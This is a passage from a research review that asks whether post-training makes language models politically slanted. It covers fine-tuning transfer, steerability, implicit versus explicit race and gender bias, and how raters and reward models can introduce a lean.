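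This happened even when raters disagreed. At the highest β, models trained on labels that favoured one side by three to one chose that side on 93% of multiple-choice questions, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With a 55–45 split, they still chose the majority side 70% of the time. Training can therefore make a model favour one side more consistently than its raters did, as the exponential in the formula predicts.

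These results show that the effects of training aren't always limited to the format used in training. If training a model to choose between two options can change what it writes when given no options, then training it on opinion questions could change what it writes in an article.

The two formats were similar, however. A free-form answer about whether to plan a trip still directly answers a question about what to do. To write an article on gun control, a model has to select facts, order them and describe people, and it could take a neutral position on gun laws without changing how it does any of these things. Dierking and colleagues also repeated the SFT experiment with political survey questions, but report only multiple-choice results for it.

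Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, found no transfer from multiple-choice questions to open-ended answers. He trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys, so that its probabilities for the options would match the shares of Americans who chose them. The match improved on questions the model hadn't seen. But when Jo asked the model for its thoughts on the death penalty and universal healthcare, and generated 100 answers to each question, the answers were not discernibly different from the original model's.

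Three differences could explain why the results disagree. Jo trained the model only to predict the letter of an option, whereas Dierking and colleagues trained their Llama model on the full sentence describing the action, which is closer to writing. He also trained it towards a spread of opinions, so the training pushed it less in any one direction. Finally, he compared the free-form answers by reading them, so he might have missed a shift that a numerical score would show.

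In other experiments, a political lean spread far beyond the subject of the training data. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. Training on right-leaning answers moved the model right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, and training on left-leaning answers moved it left. The training answers were dry, academic and factually defensible. When the researchers rewrote them in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, the shift was weaker.

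When training on one topic changes a model's answers on another, developers can't assume the change will go in the direction they intended. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two versions of a Qwen model, one trained to prefer coastal American teams and the other southern ones. The first was expected to become more liberal and the second more conservative. The models' political answers did change, but the two versions answered most questions similarly, with no clear lean either way.

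Training a model on articles has a large effect on the articles it writes. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B on political texts written from progressive and conservative viewpoints. They then tested it on 1,350 paired prompts that asked for opposite perspectives on the same topic. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 82.0% of the response pairs even-handed before the training and 49.8% after it. Refusals also fell from 8.7% to 3.8%.

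The training texts came from both political sides, but that doesn't necessarily teach a model to write balanced articles. If half the examples lean left and half lean right, a model can imitate them perfectly by writing slanted articles, half in each direction. Developers who want balanced articles probably need examples that are individually balanced. Adding right-leaning text to the training data, as some propose to fix slant, might shift the average without improving any single article.

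### Losing the ability to argue the other side

Dierking and colleagues also found that one-sided training made models less able to give the other side on request, an ability they call steerability. In the multiple-choice test, they told the model which value to follow and counted a question as a success only if the model could follow either one. Llama 3.1's success rate fell from 88% to 0.9%. After training, the models chose the trained side almost every time, even when told to follow the other.

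The loss was much smaller in free-form answers. On prompts to argue for the side they hadn't been trained on, the models' average score for following the instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12 out of 7. On prompts for the trained side, it stayed around 6.6. The models could still argue for the untrained side, but less fully.

That resembles the uneven compliance in writing tests. GPT-5.4 mini, for example, argued more strongly for urgent climate action than against it. One-sided post-training could cause this unevenness even if no developer taught the models to resist one kind of request. The experiments can't show that it did, because deployed models learn from a mixture of data rather than from one side of a single value.

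The researchers tested whether the models had become unwilling or unable to follow the instruction by asking them which of two options matched a described value. The share of questions on which Llama could do this for both sides fell from 76% to 11%. Most failures to follow an instruction occurred on questions where the model also failed to recognise the right option, so unwillingness explained few of them.

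The researchers then trained the models only to recognise which option matched which value. Steerability rose to 95%, and the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. Some of this recovery may come from practice, because the recognition prompts resembled the steering prompts. Still, a model's default position and its ability to argue for another can change separately. Evaluators who only ask models to write for a named side could therefore miss a heavy slant in the articles those models write by default.

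The political version gave weaker results, partly because the starting point was worse. The researchers used 719 Pew questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans. Before training, the model took the liberal side on 82% of the held-out questions and could follow instructions to take either side on only 46%. Training towards one side or the other reduced the 46% to 31%, and training on recognition then raised it to 66%.

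### Does hedging carry over too?

The transfer experiments mostly taught models to take a side, while the coverage explanation is about teaching them not to. The two kinds of training may carry over to other tasks differently. A model that has learned to favour individualism can express this in a multiple-choice answer, a piece of advice or an essay. A model that has learned to reply "I don't have political views" can use that reply to answer an opinion question, but the reply has no obvious place in an article.

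Whether neutrality spreads from direct questions to writing tasks may depend on whether the model learned to refuse or to give a balanced explanation. If a model learns to answer questions about gun control by giving the best arguments on each side, it could organise an article in the same way. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral conversations in WildChat and found that 62% were refusals and only 38% were balanced. Because most were refusals, training on them could make direct answers look neutral while teaching the model relatively little about how to write a balanced article.

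*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites evidence that the first token of a response largely determines whether a model refuses, because the rest of the response follows from it. If political hedging works the same way, it may depend on openings such as "As an AI", which an article with a headline never uses. Nobody has shown that it does, and a model that opens an article neutrally could still slant the rest.

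Jo's other experiment is a reason to expect more transfer. He trained the same small model on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, which are usually a few words long. Afterwards, the model cut off about one in three of its short stories before the end and often told the first half of a joke without the punchline. The habit of answering briefly can therefore spread to writing tasks where it makes no sense, although learning when to stop is much simpler than learning to hedge.

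The closest test of whether balance spreads is a control in Graham and colleagues' study. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on balanced answers to the same 200 economics questions, and its answers on other subjects moved to the right of the original model's. They conclude that even balanced economics data have right-wing implications relative to GPT-4.1. But if GPT-4.1 started left of centre, as most assistants do, the spread of balance would also have moved its answers to the right. They report the change from the original model rather than the distance from a neutral point, so the result fits both explanations.

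Nobody seems to have tested the coverage explanation directly by teaching a model to hedge on opinion questions and then grading its essays on the same issues for slant. Such an experiment would take a model that writes slanted articles and train one copy to refuse opinion questions, a second to answer them with balanced explanations, and a third on the same amount of nonpolitical material. No copy would train on political writing tasks before the test.

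If all three copies still wrote equally slanted articles, the training on direct questions would not have carried over to writing tasks, which would fit the coverage explanation. If only the copy trained on balanced explanations improved, the kind of neutrality taught in training would matter more than the kind of request used. If both politically trained copies improved, developers could reduce the slant in articles without training on articles, and the gap in today's models would need a different explanation.

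We can't answer this question by studying existing assistants. For example, GPT-5.4 mini is about as balanced in its writing as in its opinions, but this could be because balance spread from one task to the other or because OpenAI trained the model on both.

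## Does the same split appear with race and gender?

Researchers have come closer to testing the coverage explanation with racial and gender stereotypes than with politics. They have tested models before, after and sometimes during preference training, using direct questions and indirect tasks. If training that fixed the answers to direct questions had also fixed the responses to indirect tasks, it would be harder to believe that training misses political writing.

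### Direct and indirect tests

Explicit bias is stereotyping in a model's answers to direct questions about a group. Implicit bias is stereotyping in its responses to tasks that don't directly ask about the group. The two correspond roughly to stated and revealed leaning.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, measured explicit and implicit bias with nearly the same sentence. In the explicit test, the model rates its agreement with a statement such as "men relate to career as women relate to family". In the implicit test, blanks replace "men" and "women", and the model fills them from a shuffled list of five men's and five women's names.

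*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a similar word-association test. The model receives a list of words, half about careers and half about family, and writes a name such as "Ben" or "Julia" after each. The score is the share of career words paired with the man's name, plus the share of family words paired with the woman's name, minus 1, so even-handed pairing scores 0. A model that gives "Ben" to six of seven career words and "Julia" to five of seven family words scores 0.57.

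The test adapts the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair such words. Psychologists disagree about whether it measures hidden prejudice or only how often ideas occur together in people's surroundings, as Apsel and Jones (2026) explain in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. The second interpretation suits language models because it doesn't require them to have hidden beliefs.

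*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey, also covers bias in generated text and in decisions, such as whom to hire. Generated text is the most similar to political essays, but the training experiments below mostly use word associations.

### Bias during preference training

Zhao and colleagues first tested six assistants. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with 12% of stereotyped statements about gender and careers but filled in blanks stereotypically 94% of the time.

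They then trained the base versions of two small Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using DPO on Anthropic's public preference data about harmlessness. They measured both kinds of bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to nearly zero, while implicit bias stayed in the same range throughout. The coverage explanation predicts this result if the preferred answers reject openly stated stereotypes and nothing in the data rewards pairing names evenly.

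The explicit and implicit scores aren't directly comparable, though. A model that answers "neutral" to every statement scores 0% on the explicit test, but the implicit test has no neutral option. A model that picked two of the ten names at random would make the stereotyped pairing 28% of the time (5/10 × 5/9), or 50% of the time if it always picked one name from each group and assigned them at random. The six assistants' implicit scores for race were between 27% and 46%, so they may show no racial stereotyping. Their scores for gender and occupations, between 73% and 100%, clearly show stereotyping. The flat line during training is also weaker evidence if the small models were choosing names roughly at random.

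Another of the study's results doesn't fit the idea that post-training creates the split. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored about 3% on explicit bias and 72% on implicit bias, so the split existed before post-training. The assistant version scored higher than the base model on the explicit test, averaging 21%. But base models often ignore instructions, and the scoring counts anything other than agreement as unbiased, so the 3% may partly reflect unusable answers.

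### Dialect

Earlier evidence came from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models tweets in African American English and equivalents in standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They compared how likely the models were to describe each writer with words such as "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mentioned race. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard American English.

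Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to see what the feedback changed. They rated the adjectives each model associated most strongly with African Americans from −2 (very negative) to +2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rating rose from 0.22 to 1.05. When only the dialect indicated race, the average barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. They argue that common feedback datasets have no examples that would teach a model to treat the dialects equally, which is the coverage explanation applied to race. However, OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two models.

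Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided that problem by doing the training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with three preference methods: DPO; ORPO, which also learns directly from preference pairs; and RLOO, which uses a reward model. They also trained a Mistral model with DPO. For each trait, they calculated:

association = average of ln[P(trait | African American English) / P(trait | standard English)]

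A trait scores ln 2, or about 0.69, if it is twice as likely after the African American English version. An unbiased model would score 0 on every trait. Before training, Llama associated very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English and neutral traits with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much, but associations with explicitly named racial groups changed more.

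That difference depends on what happened before preference training. When the researchers applied DPO directly to the base model, the average association changed by 0.175 for dialect and −0.365 for named groups. When they first did supervised fine-tuning, as developers normally do, the changes were only 0.053 and −0.032. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning "calcifies" a model's biases, but it did so for both dialect and named groups. The study is therefore better evidence that light preference training changes little than that it fixes only explicit bias.

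Meta's own post-training, which was far more extensive, did change the dialect associations. The pattern in Llama 3 Instruct was flatter, but the model now associated nearly every trait, good or bad, more strongly with standard English.

The researchers also had GPT-3.5 Turbo translate 74,806 examples of preference data into African American English, the missing dialect, and trained on the translations, but the overall pattern remained. People had still chosen the preferred answers for being more helpful or harmless, not for treating the dialects equally. This suggests that adding political articles to the preference data may do little unless the preferred article in each pair is the more balanced one.

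### When a model doesn't recognise race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, looked inside models for the cause of the split. They wrote 9,232 prompts that matched in length, wording and content but differed in how directly they asked about race. An implicit prompt asks the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that black is related to revolver and white to wallet.

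Post-training reduced Llama 3 70B's share of biased responses to the explicit prompts from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the assistant version. On the implicit prompts, where 50% would mean no preference, it increased the share from 64.1% to 91.4%.

The words "black" and "white" can refer to races or colours. When the researchers replaced them with names such as "DeShawn" and "Jake", the assistant made the stereotyped pairing 38.5% of the time, which is a slight lean against the stereotype. When they labelled the words as colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no label. The assistant seemed to treat the unlabelled words as colours.

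To check this, the researchers used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes a word. They saved the activations for "black" and "white" in the association prompts. Then they asked the model whether a masked word referred to race or color, and inserted the saved activations in place of that word. The race-blind score is:

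race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

The changes are measured relative to the same question without the inserted activations and averaged over all layers. For example, if the activations raise the probability of "color" by 0.30 and that of "race" by 0.11, the score is 0.19. A positive score means the model represents the word more as a colour than as a race.

| Words in the association prompt | Base model | Assistant |
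|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", labelled as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names that suggest race | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The assistant represented race strongly when names made it clear, but treated the ambiguous words as colours. In the base model, both meanings were about equally available. In another test, the researchers had the models describe their own activations in words, and the assistant's descriptions mentioned race 74.4% less often than the base model's.

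Sun and colleagues propose that a model's safeguards against racial bias activate only if the model represents race. If so, making the model represent race should reduce the bias. They tested this in two ways.

First, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with activations from the prompt "Race: black and white," which reduced stereotyped pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers, such as layers 5–14 of 32, and had little or no effect after layer 18.

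Second, they fine-tuned the assistant on 431 examples in which an ambiguous question about "black" and "white" received an answer about race. This reduced stereotyped pairings to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only layers 1–20 worked just as well, while fine-tuning only the later layers reduced them to 58.7%.

The early-layer version also gave fewer biased responses to explicit prompts (11.5%, down from 61.1%). However, it sometimes offered positive remarks without answering, even when the prompt contained enough information for a clear answer. This happened in 3.7% of responses, up from 0.7% before fine-tuning. Training all the layers or only the late ones raised the rate to about 17%.

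The replacement experiment is good evidence that the representation of race affects the pairings. The fine-tuning result is harder to interpret, because some of the training answers described racial disparities and could have taught the model to avoid stereotypes directly. The experiments are also mismatched, because the researchers looked for the cause in the 8B assistant, which accepted 61.1% of explicit stereotypes, while the 70B assistant rejected most of them. The researchers also did not observe a safeguard activating.

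The pairings may not be racial bias. If the model represents "black" as a colour, it may associate the word with "guilty" because black is used figuratively for bad things. Sun and colleagues count the association as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. The experiment shows that a safeguard may depend on recognising the subject, but not that the assistant hides a racial prejudice, since the stereotype disappeared when names made race clear.

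Apsel and Jones found something similar when they let models reason before answering. Across 15 stereotypes, reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average word-association score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, though these are different models. Reasoning made almost no difference for Gemini 2.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B.

Reasoning reduced associations between race and guilt the most and associations with skin tone the least. Words for skin tone, like "dark" and "light", have many other meanings. Reasoning had no effect on associations that developers had no reason to train against, such as "cause" with negative words and "restore" with positive ones. This fits the idea that reasoning helps some models recognize social stereotypes, although the study didn't examine what the models wrote while reasoning.

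### Indirect tasks that name the group

If behaviour depends on recognition, an indirect task that names the group should produce much the same behaviour as a direct question. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*. They gave people and 11 models short descriptions of job applicants, tenants and others, varying several characteristics at once. This hides what the researcher is interested in, which makes people less likely to give the answer that sounds respectable.

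As landlords, people were less likely to invite transgender applicants to a viewing than to invite other men, but most instruction-tuned models were more likely to invite transgender women. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a word such as "trans" triggers behaviour learned in post-training, even though the task is about renting a flat.

Their hiring task included party registration. On a five-point scale, Qwen3 8B's assistant version rated its likelihood of hiring registered Republicans 0.44 points lower. People also preferred applicants with no party affiliation, so this isn't purely a quirk of the model. Still, it is one of the few measurements of partisan bias in a decision that isn't about politics.

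The same models showed more familiar stereotypes on BBQ, a benchmark of short questions about people from different groups. Its ambiguous questions don't reveal which of two people did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100, the instruction-tuned models scored between 0.4 and 5.7 for race, but between 17 and 38 for age. The groups are clear in both cases, so the models' ability to recognize them can't fully explain the difference. Developers may have trained the models more thoroughly to avoid bias about race than about age.

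In a writing test, the models continued the openings of Wikipedia articles. Their text was more often toxic when the article was about an African American than when it was about a European American. The difference was smaller in instruction-tuned models than in base models, so post-training may reduce some of the bias in free writing.

The split is not inevitable either. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) rewrote BBQ-style questions to replace each group's name with characteristics associated with that group. Three closed commercial models had almost no bias on either version. Open models were still biased on the implicit version, and Llama 3.3 70B had the highest bias score (0.39). The closed models' developers don't disclose enough to show how they achieved such low bias.

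### Seven tasks, including partisan stereotypes

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared nine kinds of bias, including political bias, by giving seven models about 45,000 prompts across seven tasks. In one example, about caste, a model that refuses to choose between a Brahmin and a Chamar to lead a temple committee may still choose "Brahmin" to complete a sentence about someone "pure and sacred".

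The study's score is the share of answers that match the stereotype, leaving out refusals:

| Task | Kind of test | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a person for a role or benefit | Explicit | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Choose the more plausible sentence | Explicit | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Write a short comparison | In between | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.98 |
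| Complete a sentence | Implicit | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Fill in a blank | Implicit | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Choose what happens next | Implicit | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Assign two people to roles | Implicit | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that models resist stereotypes in explicit tasks and reproduce them in implicit ones, but their averages support this for only three of the seven models. GPT-5.4 mini showed the opposite pattern, averaging 0.85 on explicit tasks and 0.47 on implicit ones. Scores also varied more within the implicit tasks than between the two categories, so a task's format seems to matter more than how openly it tests for bias.

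Leaving out refusals causes the same problem as discarding neutral answers in tests of values. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B scored 1.00 on choosing a person, but gave usable answers to only 136 of 2,478 prompts. Some tasks also invite stereotypes. For example, the role-assignment prompt asks for a choice based on "common societal perceptions", so a stereotyped answer may describe what people think without endorsing it.

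Partisan stereotypes had the highest average score of the nine kinds, at 0.84, compared with 0.65 for gender and 0.61 for race. Kumar and colleagues counted eight benchmarks for gender, seven for race and two for partisan bias. They suggest that developers concentrate on the biases that benchmarks measure, but acknowledge that their data can't establish this.

A model that held stereotypes about both sides would get a high partisan score, so the score doesn't measure left-wing or right-wing slant. Some of the associations may be accurate, as when a model connects a nationalist party with nationalism. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the labels, and many of the labels they disagreed with were for partisan cases.

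The study's findings on refusals are more relevant to slanted writing. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.5% of partisan prompts with negative descriptions but only 3.5% of those with positive ones. A model that avoids criticising one side and readily praises the other can produce a lopsided article that contains no hostile statements. The study doesn't report whether either party benefited more.

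### Where the comparison with politics fails

These experiments support one part of the coverage explanation, that training can change a model's answers to direct questions about a group without similarly changing its output on tasks that only hint at the group. But the political case is different. A model can miss a reference to race because "Black" can also mean a colour, whereas a request for an article on gun control names the issue plainly. For the same mechanism to apply, the model would have to recognise the issue but not that the task calls for balance.

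Questions about racial and gender stereotypes also have an agreed wrong answer. Raters can easily agree that a model shouldn't endorse the claim that black people are guilty, and BBQ can mark "cannot be determined" as correct. People don't agree on how much of a gun-control article should be about self-defence. Raters with different politics may prefer different articles, which would weaken the training signal even if the preference data included plenty of political writing.

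The direction of the bias also differs. With race, post-training reduces the stereotypes that models learn from the training text, and those that remain in indirect tasks are mostly ones it failed to remove. With politics, direct answers and essays both tend to lean left when they lean at all, and the lean is often stronger after post-training. Some of that lean may come from training against stereotypes. The models that favoured transgender tenants had probably learned to be fair to a marginalised group, but the same tendency could produce one-sided articles on gender identity, where the political parties disagree about what fairness requires.

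This also limits what Sun and colleagues' remedy could do for political writing. A model that detects race in a word-association task can decline or distribute the words evenly, but detecting that an article is political doesn't determine which facts to include, which objections to answer or how to describe the people on each side.

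## Do the raters and reward models supply the slant?

Preference training could teach a model to lean left, but only if most of the people who rate political articles lean left, their politics affect their ratings, and the model learns the resulting preference. Each of these conditions needs its own evidence, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. Liberal raters, for example, could still judge articles on clarity alone.

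### How developers choose and instruct raters

The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Applicants had to pass a screening test in which they ranked model answers by quality and flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political text. The researchers did the same tasks and generally wanted applicants to agree with them at least 75% of the time. Applicants also wrote replies to sensitive prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge.

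This process could have selected contractors by their political views, because applicants who disagreed with the researchers about which political remarks were offensive were less likely to get the job. But there is little data to check this. Nineteen contractors answered a voluntary survey. About three-quarters were under 35, most came from the US or Southeast Asia, and the gender split was fairly even. Ouyang and colleagues don't mention politics in their summary of the survey.

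The screening also raises the question of whose views the ratings represent. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgment to more cases than the developers have time for, provide evidence about something such as accuracy or community standards, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Selecting people who agree with the researchers fits the first role, so the researchers' politics may matter more than the contractors'. A developer who wanted raters to represent the public would need a representative sample, and couldn't reject applicants for disagreeing.

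The screening doesn't seem to have selected raters with unusual tastes, at least on ordinary tasks. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters without the screening test, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the screened raters did. But only 7.7% of the prompts used to train the reward model asked for opinionated content, so the two groups could agree on most tasks and still disagree about politics.

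Instructions can also push raters with different politics in the same direction. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. In its published evaluation instructions, OpenAI described harmless text as treating people with kindness and not denigrating groups, but didn't mention balance between political views. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta told the people who wrote its example answers to put harmlessness ahead of informativeness and helpfulness whenever a prompt could lead to a problematic response.

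### Do liberals and conservatives rate text differently?

Some of the best data on this come from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The researchers aimed for political balance, but conservatives were still under-represented, which suggests that a developer who doesn't aim for balance could easily end up with a left-leaning pool of raters.

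Each participant rated five responses that a model with no safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the responses 27.9% higher than liberals did for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. But ratings of toxicity, stereotyping and helpfulness did not differ significantly by political leaning.

The helpfulness result matters because general preference data mostly reward helpful answers. If liberals and conservatives don't differ on helpfulness even when the subject is gender, a left-leaning pool may not produce left-leaning ratings. People with the same politics also disagreed a lot about toxicity. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, liberals scored 0.39 and conservatives 0.33. However, the participants rated single responses about gender, rather than choosing between two articles that favour different parties.

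Some ratings may not reflect a preference. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites research from the 1960s in which people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Many had no real opinion but answered anyway. Other people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Raters can also interpret the criteria differently, with one taking "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The paper includes political neutrality among the qualities that are hard to rate reliably.

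In a study of two datasets of human feedback, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so a shift this large suggests that inconsistent raters tend to err in one direction. The study doesn't show whether that direction is politically left or right.

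This kind of inconsistency could matter for political writing, because few raters have a settled view on how much of a gun-control article should be about self-defence. If they have to choose between two articles, they may pick the warmer or more polished one, and their choice will then count in the data as a preference for that article's politics too.

### How a small majority can become a large slant

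The standard method for turning these choices into reward scores, called the Bradley–Terry model, looks for scores r that satisfy:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

Suppose two gun-control articles are equally well written, and 60% of raters prefer the left-leaning one. The difference in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. As before, training multiplies the odds of a left-leaning article by exp(β × the reward difference), which here is 1.5 to the power β. If β is 5 and the model wrote both kinds of article equally often before training, 88% of its articles will lean left afterward.

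That calculation assumes every rater chooses by politics. If only one rater in ten does, and the rest split evenly between the two articles, a pool with 60% liberals and 40% conservatives will prefer the left-leaning article only 51% of the time. With the same β, 55% of the model's articles will lean left. The effect of the raters' politics therefore depends as much on how often politics influences their choices as on how many are liberal.

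Reward models can also learn to rely too heavily on features of style that happen to be more common in the answers people prefer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found such features in the data behind four reward models. For example, if raters like inclusive language and it is more common in left-leaning articles, a reward model could score those articles higher even if no rater meant to favour them.

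Ali and colleagues used DPO to train two versions of each of seven models, one on liberals' ratings and the other on an equal number of conservatives' ratings. GPT-4o-mini then graded the responses. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness, but toxicity didn't differ significantly. For comparison, training on emotional-awareness ratings from the whole sample raised the emotional-awareness score by 0.083. The raters' politics can therefore substantially affect a trained model, but the researchers didn't measure whether they changed its political slant.

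*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on preference data chosen to favour left-wing or right-wing answers, and the model's scores on the Political Compass Test moved in the intended direction. So a model can learn a slant from preference data if the data contain a clear one. Nobody seems to have tested whether ordinary raters produce such data. Researchers could have liberals and conservatives compare the same political articles, train a model on each group's choices, and measure the slant of the articles the two models write.

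### Reward models that lean left without preference data

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for slant in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investment in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. Three open reward models trained on standard preference data gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

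To see whether the raters were responsible, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used three sizes of the base model Pythia and four datasets: questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and simple true and false statements written by GPT-4 and Gemini. They used no preference data and removed the few explicitly political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

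The lean varied by topic. The researchers estimated an overall lean and an adjustment for each topic, and adding the two gives the average advantage of the left-leaning statement. The columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful:

| Topic | Trained on preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Gun control | 0.72 | 0.05 |
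| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The truthfulness results weaken the idea that the slant comes only from raters' politics, because a reward model can lean left without learning from preference ratings. Raters could still add to the slant through ordinary preference data.

The cause of the lean is unclear. Fulay and colleagues suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones share simple features, such as words like "not". They tested this with a model that uses only sequences of up to three words, but its results matched the larger models' on only one of the four datasets. The statements themselves may be partly responsible, because many of the left-leaning ones support something while many of the right-leaning ones oppose something. A reward model that favours a positive tone could therefore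 look left-wing.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) seems to contradict this. Elle compared seven open reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, which doesn't suggest the influence of young, educated liberals. Both studies tested UltraRM and a reward model from OpenAssistant, so a difference in the models tested can't fully explain the disagreement.

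However, Fulay and colleagues tested which of two statements gets the higher score, while Elle compared how scores and people's answers are spread across all the options. Suppose a reward model's scores translate into 55% for a left-wing option and 45% for a right-wing one. A group that splits 45–55 is then a closer match than one that splits 90–10, even though the second group favours the same side as the model. The models might therefore match some groups mainly because those groups are more evenly divided. Elle found that people with more extreme ideologies tended to match worse, which fits this interpretation.

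### What reward models inherit from base models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so it may already have leanings before it sees any ratings. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while Gemma-based ones favoured words about relationships, such as "friends". In one earlier comparison of two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored variants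 of "Love" highest.

The researchers found the same difference in the base models' own word probabilities. They then trained pairs of reward models with identical preference data and settings. After about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset, the gap between Llama and Gemma had narrowed but not closed. Training on another dataset largely removed the gap after roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Two outside reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, still differed after more than 630,000 pairs.

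A base model can therefore affect an assistant twice, because the assistant starts from it and the reward model that directs the training may share its leanings. If the assistant and the reward model both come from text with more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, preference training could preserve or strengthen a left lean even if the raters were politically balanced.

Inheritance could also explain why Fulay and colleagues' truthfulness models leaned left, since they were all built on Pythia. But Christian and colleagues didn't test left-wing and right-wing positions. They found that Llama-based models favoured words about fairness and authority, while Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. Psychologists associate care and fairness more with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so each family favoured some values from each side. The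 answers were also all single words, and an inherited preference for the word "freedom" doesn't show how a reward model would score an article about guns.

### Does training for harmlessness favour the left?

Even politically balanced raters could produce a slant if the values they are told to apply favour one side. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2025) argues that these values favour the left. Developers train assistants to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which Hagendorff considers central concerns of progressive politics. Honesty means following the evidence on subjects like climate change and vaccines, where he says denial is more common on the far right. Developers don't give the same weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives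 emphasise. He concludes that harmless and honest models must lean left, and that researchers who treat this lean as a flaw are arguing against safety training.

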